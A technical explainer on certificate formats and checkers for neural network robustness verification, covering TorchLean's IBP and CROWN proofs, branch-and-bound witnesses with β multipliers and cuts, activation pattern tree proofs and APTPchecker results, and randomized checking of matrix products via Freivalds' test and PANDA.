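The main theorem about boxes is in TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect*. The theorem shows that every value in the network lies in its box if every node comes after its inputs, the graph contains only supported operations, the network's inputs lie in their boxes, and every other box is exactly what the IBP rule computes from earlier ones. The proof is by induction over the nodes. It covers linear layers, ReLUs, addition, subtraction, entrywise multiplication, sigmoid, tanh, sine and cosine. For sine and cosine, the rule takes the function's value at the interval's midpoint, adds and subtracts half the interval's width, and clips the results to [-1, 1]. These bounds are valid because neither function ever changes faster than its input.

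A second theorem, in TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)*, covers the linear bounds. If every stored bound is what the step rule computes, and the step rule is sound, then every value lies between its two linear functions. The theorem doesn't assume a particular rule, so it applies to plain CROWN, α-CROWN and the version with phases, but the rule's soundness is a hypothesis that must be proved separately. According to TorchLean's *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)*, a separate module contains these proofs for the α and α/β rules, operation by operation.

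For a ReLU, the proof requires slopes between 0 and 1, phases that fit the box, and a value z that lies in the box. The last condition depends on the hidden intervals. The IBP theorem can establish it when the boxes come from IBP. For tighter boxes, the user has to assume it or prove it another way.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| IBP boxes contain the true values | proved for the supported operations |
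| sound steps give sound bounds for the whole graph | proved |
| ReLU lines are correct when z lies in its box | proved |
| the numbers in a particular file match | executed in floating point |
| boxes not computed by IBP | assumed |
| conversion of the network into Lean's format | partly proved, otherwise assumed |

The proofs are about real numbers, but the checkers that read certificate files use 64-bit floating point, and TorchLean has no complete theorem connecting the two for CROWN. The checkers' tolerance widens this gap because the theorems require exact equality. The paper presents an outward-only test for IBP boxes in a schematic listing. According to TorchLean's *Common Certificate Helpers*, the released code instead checks for approximate equality within an absolute tolerance, because JSON stores numbers in decimal. This check can reject boxes rounded outward and accept slightly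 narrow ones.

TorchLean also has its own bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic that Lean can prove theorems about, but it is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, a search for counterexamples took about 1,212 seconds in this model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

Lean's floating-point type has changed since the May release and is no longer opaque in version 4.33.0 (2026), which came out in August. The paper had given that opacity as the reason Lean's kernel could not reason about ordinary floating-point results. TorchLean's project overview, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, describes a tool that proves bounds on the rounding errors of the library's operations. Such bounds could replace the fixed tolerance with a justified one, though the description does not mention such a change to the node certificates.

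TorchLean separates three claims that are easy to confuse. A successful run shows that the checker accepted a file. Concluding that the bound holds also requires the soundness theorem and all its hypotheses. A Lean proof of the property further requires kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the file.

Another tool, ny, avoids the tolerance. For fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, it recomputes the CROWN bound in exact fractions and writes out the multipliers of a Farkas certificate together with the linear constraints they combine. The arithmetic is therefore exact, but the constraints must also be true, and the chord constraint for an unstable neuron is true only if the neuron's interval is correct.

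### Leaf files from α,β-CROWN

TorchLean can also read a much smaller file from α,β-CROWN itself. When α,β-CROWN splits the input region into boxes, the final boxes are called leaves, and each has its own lower bounds. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, the file contains a root box and, for each leaf, its box, its lower bounds, the thresholds they have to exceed, and the position of one bound that exceeds its threshold.

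Lean checks that each leaf lies inside the root, that every leaf marked as verified has at least one bound above its threshold, and that the dimensions match. It doesn't recompute the bounds, and it couldn't from this file, because the file contains no slopes or hidden intervals. For the example network at c = 0.4, a file with the single leaf [-1, 1], a lower bound of 0.114 and a threshold of 0 would pass.

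The test that each leaf box lies inside the root box is weak because the exporter computes the root as the smallest box around all the leaves, so every leaf it writes passes. The documented checks don't test whether the leaves cover the root. *TorchLean* describes a coverage check for branch-and-bound certificates in general, but this version of the leaf format doesn't have one.

A leaf file can reveal a damaged export or a leaf that the solver mistakenly marked as verified, but not a wrong hidden interval. The developers acknowledge that they trust the solver's numerical bounds.

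### Thirty MNIST properties

*TorchLean* includes one small test on competition-style problems, with 30 properties of fully connected networks for MNIST handwritten digits. A Python program converts each network and property into a file for Lean, which then computes bounds in 64-bit floating point. For comparison, the developers ran α-CROWN outside Lean, once on a CPU and once on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

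| Where it ran | Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | IBP | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with tuned slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| outside, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| outside, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The CROWN runs in Lean used a version that works backwards from the property, whereas the node certificates use a forward step. The run in the third row used imported slopes that an outside optimizer had tuned. This cut the time by more than a third but proved nothing more, and the paper doesn't explain the speed-up.

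The developers suggest that tighter results would typically need better hidden intervals, splitting into cases, or both. The example network shows how better hidden intervals could tighten the result. With IBP's interval for z, the pass for y uses only chords, so the final bound stays at -0.15 whatever the slopes are, and only a better interval can improve it.

But the test doesn't establish that this happened on the MNIST networks. The paper doesn't state which hidden intervals the outside runs used, and it reports no run in which Lean received those intervals along with the slopes. Such a run would show how much of the gap the intervals account for and how many of the 13 outside proofs Lean can confirm. The 6 proofs in Lean come from Lean's own bound calculations, so they don't measure how often Lean can confirm α-CROWN's results.

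The paper also reports a far shorter time, 0.032 milliseconds per image on average and 0.057 at most, for checking the robustness of a classifier of 8 × 8 digit images. The classifier labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certifies 318 of those against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. Some of the other 31 may be robust too, because the test compares separate bounds on the class scores and ignores that all the scores depend on the same pixels. The classifier is a single linear layer with no hidden neurons and therefore no bound chain, so its checking time doesn't indicate how long re-checking hidden intervals in a deeper network would take.

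## Branch-and-bound: recording the region on which each bound holds

When one bound for the whole input region is too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. The verifier keeps dividing unproved cases until every case has a positive bound or time runs out. The cases form a tree whose *root* is the original problem and whose *leaves* are the undivided cases. Each bound holds only in its own case, so the witness has to record the cases as well as the numbers.

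### Splitting the problem and covering every case

Verifiers split either on the sign of an unstable neuron or on the input box. The example network at c = 0.6 shows both. With IBP's interval [-0.5, 1.5] for z, a single backward pass gave y ≥ -0.15, which was too weak to verify the property.

Splitting on the sign of z gives one case with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0. In the first, h3 = 0 and y = 0.6. In the second, h3 = z, so

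y = 0.6 - z = 1.1 - h1 - h2 ≥ 0.1,

because the chords of h1 and h2 add up to 1. Both bounds are positive, which proves the property without a better interval for z.

Splitting the input box at x = 0 also works. On [0, 1], h1 is active and h2 is inactive, so IBP gives z ∈ [-0.5, 0.5], and the backward pass gives y ≥ 0.6 - 0.5x ≥ 0.1. The other half is symmetric. The whole gain comes from recomputing the intervals. With the root's intervals, the backward pass gives a constant lower bound of -0.15, which is the same on a smaller box.

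A checker must confirm that each bound is correct and that the cases cover the whole region. For example, at c = 0.4, a witness that contains only the case z ≤ 0 has a correct bound, y ≥ 0.4, but the property is false because some inputs in the missing case violate it.

The safest design is to store the splits instead of the cases. For each split, the witness records either a neuron or an input coordinate with a cut point, and the checker creates both halves itself. The cases therefore cover the whole region as long as every leaf has a proof. A tree with 230 leaves has 229 splits to store. Using the same cut point for both halves also prevents gaps, such as the one between the separately written boxes [-1, 0.3] and [0.31, 1].

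If the witness lists only the leaves, the checker has to test whether they cover every case. For sign splits, a leaf that fixes the signs of d neurons covers a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of all sign patterns. If every pair of leaves fixes opposite signs for at least one neuron, the leaves don't overlap, and they cover every sign pattern exactly when their fractions add up to 1. TorchLean's leaf files, which list boxes, have no documented test of this kind.

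### The multiplier β

A sign assumption makes the neuron's ReLU linear, as for a stable neuron. It also restricts the inputs to those that satisfy it. Ordinary CROWN cannot use this restriction when it concretizes over the whole box, but β-CROWN adds the restriction to the backward pass.

Suppose the pass has just crossed the ReLUs of layer j and reached

t ≥ a·z⁽ʲ⁾ + d.

If the branch assumes zᵢ ≥ 0, then -βzᵢ is at most 0 for any β ≥ 0. Adding it to the right-hand side can only lower that side, so the inequality stays true everywhere in the branch. If the branch assumes zᵢ ≤ 0, the same holds for +βzᵢ. The update is therefore

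aᵢ ← aᵢ - β if the branch assumes zᵢ ≥ 0,

aᵢ ← aᵢ + β if the branch assumes zᵢ ≤ 0,

and the pass continues as before. It may seem odd to lower the right-hand side on purpose. The reason is that the term penalizes inputs outside the branch. For those inputs the added term is positive, so it raises the linear function exactly where concretization would otherwise find a misleadingly low value.

Wang and colleagues derive this rule with Lagrange multipliers, the standard way to move a constraint into the quantity being minimized. They tune the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps. With fixed hidden intervals, the best multipliers and slopes give the same result as a linear program that includes the sign assumptions. A checker tests that each multiplier is non-negative and repeats the pass, so it doesn't need that theorem or the optimization.

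To see the multiplier at work, give the example network a different output,

v = 0.6 - h1 + 2h3,

whose true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5. If all slopes have to be 0 or 1, the best CROWN bound without a split is -0.4. (A slope of 0.5 for h3 would prove the property at once, but larger networks don't always have such a way out.)

In the branch z ≤ 0, h3 is 0 and v = 0.6 - h1. The chord of h1 gives -0.4, reached at x = 1, where z is 0.5 and the assumption fails. Adding βz gives

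v ≥ 0.6 - 0.5β - (1 - β)h1 + βh2.

At β = 1 the h1 term disappears, and v ≥ 0.1 because h2 is never negative. In the branch z ≥ 0, v = -0.4 + h1 + 2h2. Subtracting z gives 0.1 + h2, so the bound is again 0.1.

The producer doesn't have to find the best multiplier. In the branch z ≤ 0, β = 0.9 gives a lower bound of 0.05, which still proves the property, while β = 2 gives -0.4, which is valid but too loose to prove it. But a negative multiplier can make the bound false. For the original output at c = 0.4, the branch z ≥ 0 has y = 0.4 - z. With β = -1, the update adds z and the claimed lower bound becomes 0.4, although y is -0.1 at x = 1.

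Some branches contain no inputs. For example, a branch that assumes h1 and h2 are both inactive and z ≥ 0 is empty, because h1 = h2 = 0 makes z = -0.5. At c = 0.4 the pass gives y ≥ 0.9 + 0.5β, a lower bound that grows without limit as β increases. Wang and colleagues use this growth to detect empty branches. The checker can accept any positive bound there without testing whether the branch is empty, because every bound holds on a branch with no inputs.

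Multipliers take up little space because each pass has one number per assumed sign. They are easy to keep because auto_LiRPA by default saves the slopes, multipliers and bounds from the best iteration of its optimization.

### Assumed signs, proved signs and region labels

A checker uses the same relaxation line for a neuron whether its sign is assumed or proved, but an assumed sign requires a proof covering the opposite case elsewhere in the tree. An interval such as [0.3, 2] removes this requirement because it proves that the neuron is active throughout the region where the interval holds.

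Wang and colleagues treat a neuron's lower limit as at least 0 if the branch assumes the neuron is active, and its upper limit as at most 0 if the branch assumes it is inactive. The interval [-0.5, 0.5] for z then becomes [0, 0.5] in the active branch and [-0.5, 0] in the inactive one. If the stored data contains only [0, 0.5], a reader can't tell whether the producer proved the lower limit of 0 or assumed it. TorchLean's phase vector doesn't solve this problem, because its checker accepts a phase only if the box already implies it.

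Each stored interval needs a *region label* consisting of an input box and a list of assumed signs. The interval must contain the neuron's value for every input in the box that satisfies the assumptions.

At c = 0.4, the interval [-0.5, 0] for z is correct when labeled z ≤ 0. In that branch h3 = 0, so y ≥ 0.4 holds. If the producer stores the interval without the label, the checker may also use it in the branch z ≥ 0. Because the upper limit is 0, the checker treats the neuron as inactive, takes h3 = 0 and again gets y ≥ 0.4. The checker then has a positive bound for both branches and has made no arithmetic error, but x = 1 gives y = -0.1.

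With the correct interval [0, 0.5], the branch z ≥ 0 gives

y = 0.4 - z = 0.9 - h1 - h2 ≥ -0.1,

and no non-negative multiplier improves on it. The checker answers "unknown", as it should for a false property.

In this small case, a checker could flag an upper limit of 0 as suspicious under the assumption z ≥ 0. In a deeper network, a producer might assume a sign in layer 2 and obtain a narrower interval for a neuron in layer 5. If that interval ends up in the wrong branch, the checker can't detect the error from the interval itself.

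An interval with label S can be reused in a branch with label T if every input allowed by T is also allowed by S. This holds whenever T's box lies inside S's box and T's list of signs includes all of S's. Root intervals are labeled with the full box and no signs, so they hold in every branch, and the witness needs to store them only once.

The containment test needs two changes for branch intervals. Each backward pass may use multipliers for signs assumed in earlier layers. If the branch also assumes the target neuron's own sign, the checker clips the recomputed interval at 0 before comparing. In the branch z ≤ 0, the passes give [-0.5, 0.5], which the checker clips to [-0.5, 0], and the stored interval must contain this clipped interval. The induction over layers then works for inputs in the branch as it did for the whole region.

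### When α,β-CROWN reuses root intervals

The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper describes a verifier that optimizes the hidden intervals again in each branch, with separate slopes and multipliers for them. Their appendix says that the verifier in the experiments instead computed all hidden intervals once, before the first split, and then updated only those of the neurons it split on. Recomputing all of them in every branch was possible but too slow for their networks. The resulting bounds were looser, but the verifier could examine many more branches in the same time, which worked better for most models. auto_LiRPA similarly leaves hidden intervals fixed by default.

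A witness for such a run contains one set of root intervals with the slopes that confirm them, the tree of splits, and, for each leaf, the slopes and multipliers of the final pass. The checker can derive a split neuron's interval by clipping its root interval.

Suppose the network with 2.9 million parameters needs 230 leaves for one property. If each leaf stores its own slopes for all 3,072 hidden neurons, it takes about 12 kB, and all 230 take 2.8 MB. If the producer recomputed every hidden interval in every leaf, the intervals and shared slopes would add another 11 MB, while fully separate slopes would take 5.8 GB.

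Trees can be far larger than this. On the small Base network, Wang and colleagues' best configuration examined about 208,000 branches per property on average, compared with 41 on the Deep network. At 12 kB per leaf, 100,000 leaves would take 1.2 GB. The producer could store less by letting each leaf inherit its parent's slopes and recording only those that differ, because any slope between 0 and 1 is valid in any branch.

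Reusing root intervals is a choice made for speed, so a checker shouldn't assume that every run does it. Users can change the default, and later additions to α,β-CROWN tighten hidden intervals during the search. Zhou and colleagues developed Clip-and-Verify because leading verifiers struggle to tighten these intervals efficiently, even though the intervals strongly affect the final bound. Wang and colleagues' account also concerns sign splits, whereas after an input split, recomputing the intervals can provide all of the benefit, as the example showed. If each bound is labeled with the region on which it holds, the checker doesn't need to know whether the producer reused or recomputed the intervals.

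### Cutting planes and facts about counterexamples

A *cutting plane*, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes points allowed by the relaxation but irrelevant to the proof. A cut can constrain several neurons together, which the separate lines for each ReLU can't do. GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, runs an integer-programming solver on the CPU to find cuts while the GPU explores branches.

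The backward pass handles a cut in the same way as a sign assumption. The cut has the form g ≤ 0, where g is a linear expression in the values of the neurons. For any γ ≥ 0, the pass can add γg to the right-hand side of its inequality without making that inequality false. The checker again tests the sign of γ and repeats the pass.

But a sign assumption is true in its branch by definition, and a cut may simply be wrong. At c = 0.4, a backward pass with the correct interval for z gives

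y ≥ 0.4 - 0.5(h1 + h2).

Suppose the witness contains the cut h1 + h2 ≤ 0.7. With γ = 0.5, the bound becomes 0.4 - 0.35 = 0.05, which appears to prove a false property. The cut is invalid because it excludes x = 1, where h1 + h2 = 1. The witness therefore needs a justification for each cut. The checker can confirm a simple cut, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 1, by treating it as a separate target and running a backward pass. For a cut that depends on whole-number reasoning, the witness has to include the derivation, or the checker has to solve a separate integer program.

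BICCOS, also part of α,β-CROWN, derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports that BICCOS can generate hundreds of useful cuts during the search and increases the number of properties proved on a wide range of benchmarks. A solved branch rules out a combination of signs. If the verifier has proved the property wherever neurons A and B are both active, no counterexample can have both active. If the variables sA and sB are 1 when their neurons are active and 0 otherwise, the cut is sA + sB ≤ 1.

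Every counterexample satisfies such a cut, but some other inputs violate it. For example, at c = 0.6, a proof for the branch z ≥ 0 shows that no counterexample has h3 active. But h3 is active at x = 1, where the property holds.

To confirm the cut, the checker needs the proof of the branch it came from. BICCOS also strengthens cuts by dropping assumptions that seem to have little influence, and the stronger cut needs a proof with fewer assumptions. BICCOS searches several trees to find more cuts, so the witness may have to include branches that are not leaves of the final tree. As with intervals, two branches must not rely on each other's cuts.

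INVPROP can tighten hidden intervals by a similar argument. It assumes that the property is violated, y ≤ 0, and asks which hidden values remain possible. Return to c = 0.6 with IBP's interval [-0.5, 1.5] for z, where the chord gave y ≥ 0.225 - 0.75z. For a counterexample, y ≤ 0, so for any γ ≥ 0,

z ≥ z + γy ≥ (1 - 0.75γ)z + 0.225γ.

At γ = 4/3 the first term vanishes, leaving z ≥ 0.3. Any counterexample must therefore have z in [0.3, 1.5]. This makes h3 active, and the pass gives y = 1.1 - h1 - h2 ≥ 0.1, which contradicts y ≤ 0, so the property holds.

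For most inputs, z lies outside the interval [0.3, 1.5]. At x = 0, for instance, z is -0.5. If a checker used this interval as a root interval for the property h3 > 0.2 and stopped the pass at z, it would accept the property even though h3 = 0 at x = 0. The region label therefore also has to record the assumption y ≤ 0, including the value of c.

This method also departs from the layer order of the earlier induction. The new interval for z depends on the chord of h3, which depends on the old interval for z. The checker has already confirmed the old interval, so the argument isn't circular, but the witness must keep both intervals. Its entries can be numbered so that each one depends only on lower-numbered entries.

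| Stored fact | Holds for | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| root interval | every input in the region | slopes |
| branch interval | inputs that satisfy the branch's assumptions | slopes and multipliers |
| cut from an integer-programming solver | the region in which the solver derived it | a derivation or a separate proof |
| cut from a solved branch | counterexamples to the same property | the proof of that branch |
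| interval that assumes a violation | counterexamples to the same property | earlier intervals, slopes and a multiplier for the output |

### The activation pattern tree format

A much smaller witness stores only the cases and leaves the checker to prove each one. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer introduced this format, called activation pattern tree proofs (APTP), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025) and added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Any verifier that splits on neuron signs can produce it and only has to record the assumed signs whenever it proves a branch.

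The syntax resembles SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. This is a possible file for the example network at c = 0.6:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_3 ReLU)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
(assert (or
  (and (< N_3 0))
  (and (>= N_3 0))))
```

The first five lines declare the input, the output and the hidden neurons with their activation function. The next two give the input region. The line after that is the negated property, y ≤ 0, because the checker has to show that no input satisfies everything in the file. The last assertion lists the leaves, one per `and`. Each `and` contains the signs assumed on the path from the root to that leaf.

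The format omits weights, intervals, slopes and multipliers. The checker reads the weights from the network's ONNX file. For a tree of 230 leaves with about eight signs each, the list takes roughly 26 kB, about as much as the hidden intervals of the 2.9-million-parameter network.

Duong and colleagues use an example with two inputs and four hidden neurons. The verifier splits first on neuron 4 and proves the inactive case without further splitting. In the active case, it splits on neuron 2, proves the inactive half, then splits the remaining half on neuron 1. The four leaves cover 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the sign patterns, which add up to 1.

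The checker, APTPchecker, works as follows:

1. Test that the leaves form a proper tree, in which every split has both an active and an inactive child. Otherwise, report an error.
2. Translate the network, the input region and the negated property into a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.
3. For each leaf, add its sign assumptions and ask the solver Gurobi whether any solution exists.
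4. If a leaf has a solution, answer "uncertified". If none does, answer "certified".

The verifier in *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) keeps a fuller record. It writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format for recording the reasoning steps of logic solvers.

### The neuron intervals inside the solver's model

Omitting the intervals from the file doesn't remove them from the argument. APTPchecker describes each ReLU h = ReLU(z) by

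h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ su, h ≤ z - l(1 - s), s ∈ {0, 1},

where s is 1 if the neuron is active and [l, u] is its pre-activation interval. If s = 1, the constraints reduce to h = z with 0 ≤ z ≤ u. If s = 0, they reduce to h = 0 with l ≤ z ≤ 0. The description is exact as long as z lies in [l, u].

If the interval is too narrow, the model leaves out real behaviour of the network. For example, suppose c = 0.4 and z is given the false interval [-0.5, 0.2]. A counterexample needs h3 ≥ 0.4, but the model limits h3 to at most 0.2. Gurobi correctly reports that neither leaf has a solution, so the checker certifies a false property.

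An interval that is too wide does much less harm here than in CROWN, because it only makes the solver slower. With [-0.5, 1.5], the model still describes the ReLU exactly, since s can only be 0 or 1.

The file contains no intervals, so a faulty producer can't supply a false one. APTPchecker computes them itself, layer by layer. It first estimates each neuron's bounds, then tries to tighten the bounds of neurons that still look unstable by solving optimization problems. If this shows that a neuron is stable, the checker replaces its ReLU with a linear equation, which removes one binary variable from the solver's problem. The check therefore still relies on a chain of bounds, whose correctness depends on APTPchecker's own code and on Gurobi.

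APTPchecker computes these intervals once, for the whole tree, so they are root intervals and need no labels. The submitted draft of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests recomputing them for parts of the tree, where more neurons may be stable. Such a checker would have to use each new interval only in the subtree it was computed for.

The same draft's argument that the checker is correct relies on every leaf reducing to a simple linear program. A leaf reduces to one only if it fixes the sign of every unstable neuron. Most leaves fix far fewer, and the solver has to consider both states of the others. In principle, a proof file with no splits would be valid and would leave the entire problem to Gurobi. The tree is a guide for dividing up the work, so after proving a leaf, APTPchecker tries its parent. If the parent also has no solution, the checker skips the remaining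 leaves below it. It also checks separate parts of the tree in parallel.

### Results for activation pattern trees

Duong and colleagues tested 16 ReLU networks, eight fully connected and eight convolutional. The fully connected ones have 64 to 3,072 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters, and the convolutional ones have 320 to 3,920 neurons and up to 180,000 parameters. Each network came with 25 true properties, making 400 problems in total. The test didn't include residual networks because the checker doesn't support them.

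According to the submitted draft, NeuralSAT and APTPchecker together completed 363 problems within a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, which included the original search. Marabou and its checker, which confirms Farkas certificates, completed 70.

| Networks | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | Marabou with its checker |
|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 186 of 200 | 69 of 200 |
| convolutional | 177 of 200 | 1 of 200 |

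This comparison reflects the strength of both the verifiers and the checkers. Marabou's checker can confirm only what Marabou has proved, so a low total may be due to either program.

The conference presentation instead compares the two checkers on the same 54 problems, all proved by Marabou. Its table gives Marabou's checker a mean time of 4 seconds and a median of 204, which is impossible. If half of the times are at least 204 seconds, the mean is at least 102. The two column headings are almost certainly swapped, and with that correction the times in seconds are:

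| Checker | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's | 4 | 204 | 785 |
| APTPchecker | 3 | 9 | 38 |

The checkers take similar times on easy problems, but APTPchecker is more than 20 times as fast on the hard ones. This comparison is better evidence about the checkers than the totals of 363 and 70, though it covers only problems that Marabou could solve.

APTPchecker also checked proofs from two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Each configuration proved between 337 and 400 problems. APTPchecker certified between 93.7 and 99.4 percent of each configuration's proofs, and the rest are not known to be wrong.

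The two verifiers divide the work differently:

| Verifier | Leaves, mean | Leaves, median | Unstable neurons left, mean | Unstable neurons left, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

α,β-CROWN produces more leaves, but each is usually easier for the solver. Duong and colleagues suggest that a producer could deliberately split further to give the checker smaller problems that it can solve in parallel.

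Most trees in the submitted draft had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but 17 were larger, and the largest had more than 10,000. Skipping leaves below a proved parent and finding stable neurons cut the subproblems to fewer than 1,000 in every case. Together, these steps increased the number of completed problems by 46 percent.

No format can guarantee small trees. With N unstable neurons, a tree may need as many as 2ᴺ leaves. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced Marabou's certificates, points out that a method for producing short proofs of every true property would show that NP = coNP, an unproven claim in complexity theory that most researchers expect to be false.

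APTPchecker's own code is about 600 lines of Python for the core and 200 for the optimizations. The abstract of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes the algorithm as proven correct, but the proof assumes that the solver is correct. Duong and colleagues tested a simplified version of about 100 lines with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program. This version left out the optimizations and replaced Gurobi's answer with a simple stand-in. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths but reached its time limit before producing a final result.

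The larger trusted component is Gurobi. Users can't inspect its source code, and it calculates in floating point. If it wrongly reports that a leaf has no solution, the checker accepts the leaf. α,β-CROWN also uses Gurobi for some benchmarks, so one fault could affect both the proof and its check. The draft suggests running several solvers as a safeguard. Marabou's false proofs in 2023 came from the way it used an external solver, which is a reason to take that suggestion seriously.

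## Checking stored matrix products without recomputing them

Nearly all the arithmetic in a backward pass comes from products AW, where A has one row of coefficients per target neuron and W holds a layer's weights. In the network with 2.9 million parameters, re-checking the hidden intervals takes 5.4 billion multiplications, which come from six such products. If the witness stores these products, the checker can verify them with randomized tests, which take a small fraction of the work of recomputing them.

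### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the test in 1977. It checks whether C = AB for n × n matrices by choosing a random vector v, computing Bv and then A(Bv), and comparing the result with Cv. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB the ordinary way takes n³. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits the test with opening up the study of certifying algorithms, where checking an answer should take much less work than recomputing it.

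Take these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 1], AB = [4 2; 10 4].

Suppose the witness stores C = [4 2; 10 5], where the last entry should be 4. With v = (0, 1), the checker computes A(Bv) = (2, 4) and Cv = (2, 5), so it rejects. With v = (1, 0), both results are (4, 10), so it doesn't detect the error. Two of the four vectors with entries 0 or 1 detect it.

To bound the error probability, let E = C - AB. The test accepts exactly when Ev = 0, so a correct product always passes. If C is wrong, some row of E has a non-zero entry, say in column j. For any choice of the other entries of v, at most one value of vⱼ makes that row's product with v zero. If the checker draws each entry from p equally likely values, a false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p. For arithmetic modulo the prime 2⁶¹ - 1, that is less than one in 10¹⁸. Repeating the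 test s times with independent vectors reduces the bound to p⁻ˢ.

Several false products in one witness don't increase the risk, because all of them would have to pass. The checker can append b to W as an extra column, so the biases need no separate test.

For the six products in the larger network, one round of tests takes about 17 million multiplications, roughly 320 times fewer than recomputing them. The checker must still do the ReLU steps and concretization in full, which involves another 11 million coefficients. The test also saves nothing in the final pass for a single property, where A has only one row. *Maverick* (2026) points out that in the similar case of a matrix times a vector, the direct calculation already takes only about n² operations.

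The test saves less time on real hardware than operation counts suggest. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured ten repetitions of the test in 32-bit arithmetic and found that its overhead relative to the multiplication falls in proportion to 1/n. But fast chips run large square products near their top speed, while the thin products in the test are limited by memory access, so the test saves time only for larger matrices.

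The producer must commit to the product before the checker draws v. If the producer knew that v would be (1, 1), it could store [4 2; 11 3]. The two errors in the second row would cancel, and both sides would equal (6, 14). *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) prevents this by deriving the vectors from a label tied to the stored product. It also requires later steps to use the same matrices that were tested. In a CROWN checker, A must therefore be the output of the checker's own ReLU step, and C must be the matrix it uses in the next ReLU step.

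### Why the test needs exact arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, A(Bv) and Cv agree whenever C is correct. In floating point they usually don't, because addition is not associative. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency"* (2016) identifies this problem in a published scheme for handing matrix multiplication to an untrusted cloud service. The scheme's checking equation holds over finite fields but not for rounded real numbers.

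A tolerance would let correct products pass, but also products with small errors. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, analyse a version with normally distributed random vectors and account for rounding. The chance of missing a fault then depends on the fault and on the floating-point precision. This is acceptable for detecting hardware faults, their main concern, but a faulty CROWN producer could make many small errors, all in the unsafe direction.

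A floating-point checker can still use the test to detect errors larger than a tolerance t if it draws each entry of v at random from 1 and -1. If a stored coefficient is wrong by more than t, flipping the sign of the matching entry of v changes the difference between the two sides by more than 2t, so the difference exceeds t for at least one of the two signs. Each test therefore catches the error with probability at least one half, and the chance that 20 tests all miss it is less than one in a million. If all 20 tests pass, the checker can treat every coefficient as uncertain by t and widen the bound accordingly, as it does for its own rounding errors. The tolerance t must also cover the rounding in the test itself.

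Fixed-point numbers avoid the problem. They are integers with an agreed scale, so 0.75 becomes 75 at scale 100. Products of integer matrices are exact, and the checker can compare them modulo a large prime p. If every entry is smaller than p/2 in absolute value, entries that agree modulo p are equal. However, multiplying two numbers also multiplies their scales, so the producer has to scale the results back down after each layer, which requires rounding.

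### PANDA: proving the chain without showing the weights

Freivalds' test requires the checker to know the weights, which the network's owner may want to keep secret. The owner could publish a *commitment*, a cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them. But as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes, a commitment alone doesn't let the checker multiply the secret weights by a random vector.

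PANDA, the system by Zhong and colleagues, fills this gap with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. It covers the whole CROWN calculation:

1. The owner and the checker agree on the input region, the layer widths and the property.
2. The owner runs CROWN in fixed-point arithmetic and records every interval, relaxation line and intermediate matrix.
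3. The owner commits to the weights and to all the recorded values.
4. For each operation in the run, the owner proves either a matrix equation or a table lookup.
5. The checker works out from the public data which proofs there should be. It rejects the submission if any proof fails, or if one is missing, duplicated, superfluous or in the wrong place.

For matrix products, PANDA uses a protocol that Justin Thaler published in 2013. It resembles Freivalds' test but has a random vector on each side, so the claim shrinks to a single number:

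uCv = (uA)·(Bv).

For 2 × 2 matrices, the checker picks random numbers r and s and sets u = (1 - r, r) and v = (1 - s, s). With r = 2 and s = 3, the matrices from the earlier example give uA = (5, 6) and Bv = (-4, 1), so (uA)(Bv) = 5 × (-4) + 6 × 1 = -14. The value of uCv is also -14 for the correct C, but -8 for the false one.

The checker can't compute uA or Bv, because A and B are secret. The owner therefore draws a straight line through each pair of values. The line 5 + t equals 5 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1, and the line -4 + 5t equals -4 and 1 there. The owner sends their product,

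g(t) = (5 + t)(-4 + 5t) = 5t² + 21t - 20.

The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = -14 and then picks a random t, say 3, where g(3) = 88. The owner then only has to show that the two lines equal 8 and 11 at t = 3, since 8 × 11 = 88. Each value is a weighted sum of the entries of one committed matrix, with weights the checker knows. The commitment scheme lets the owner prove such a sum without revealing the entries.

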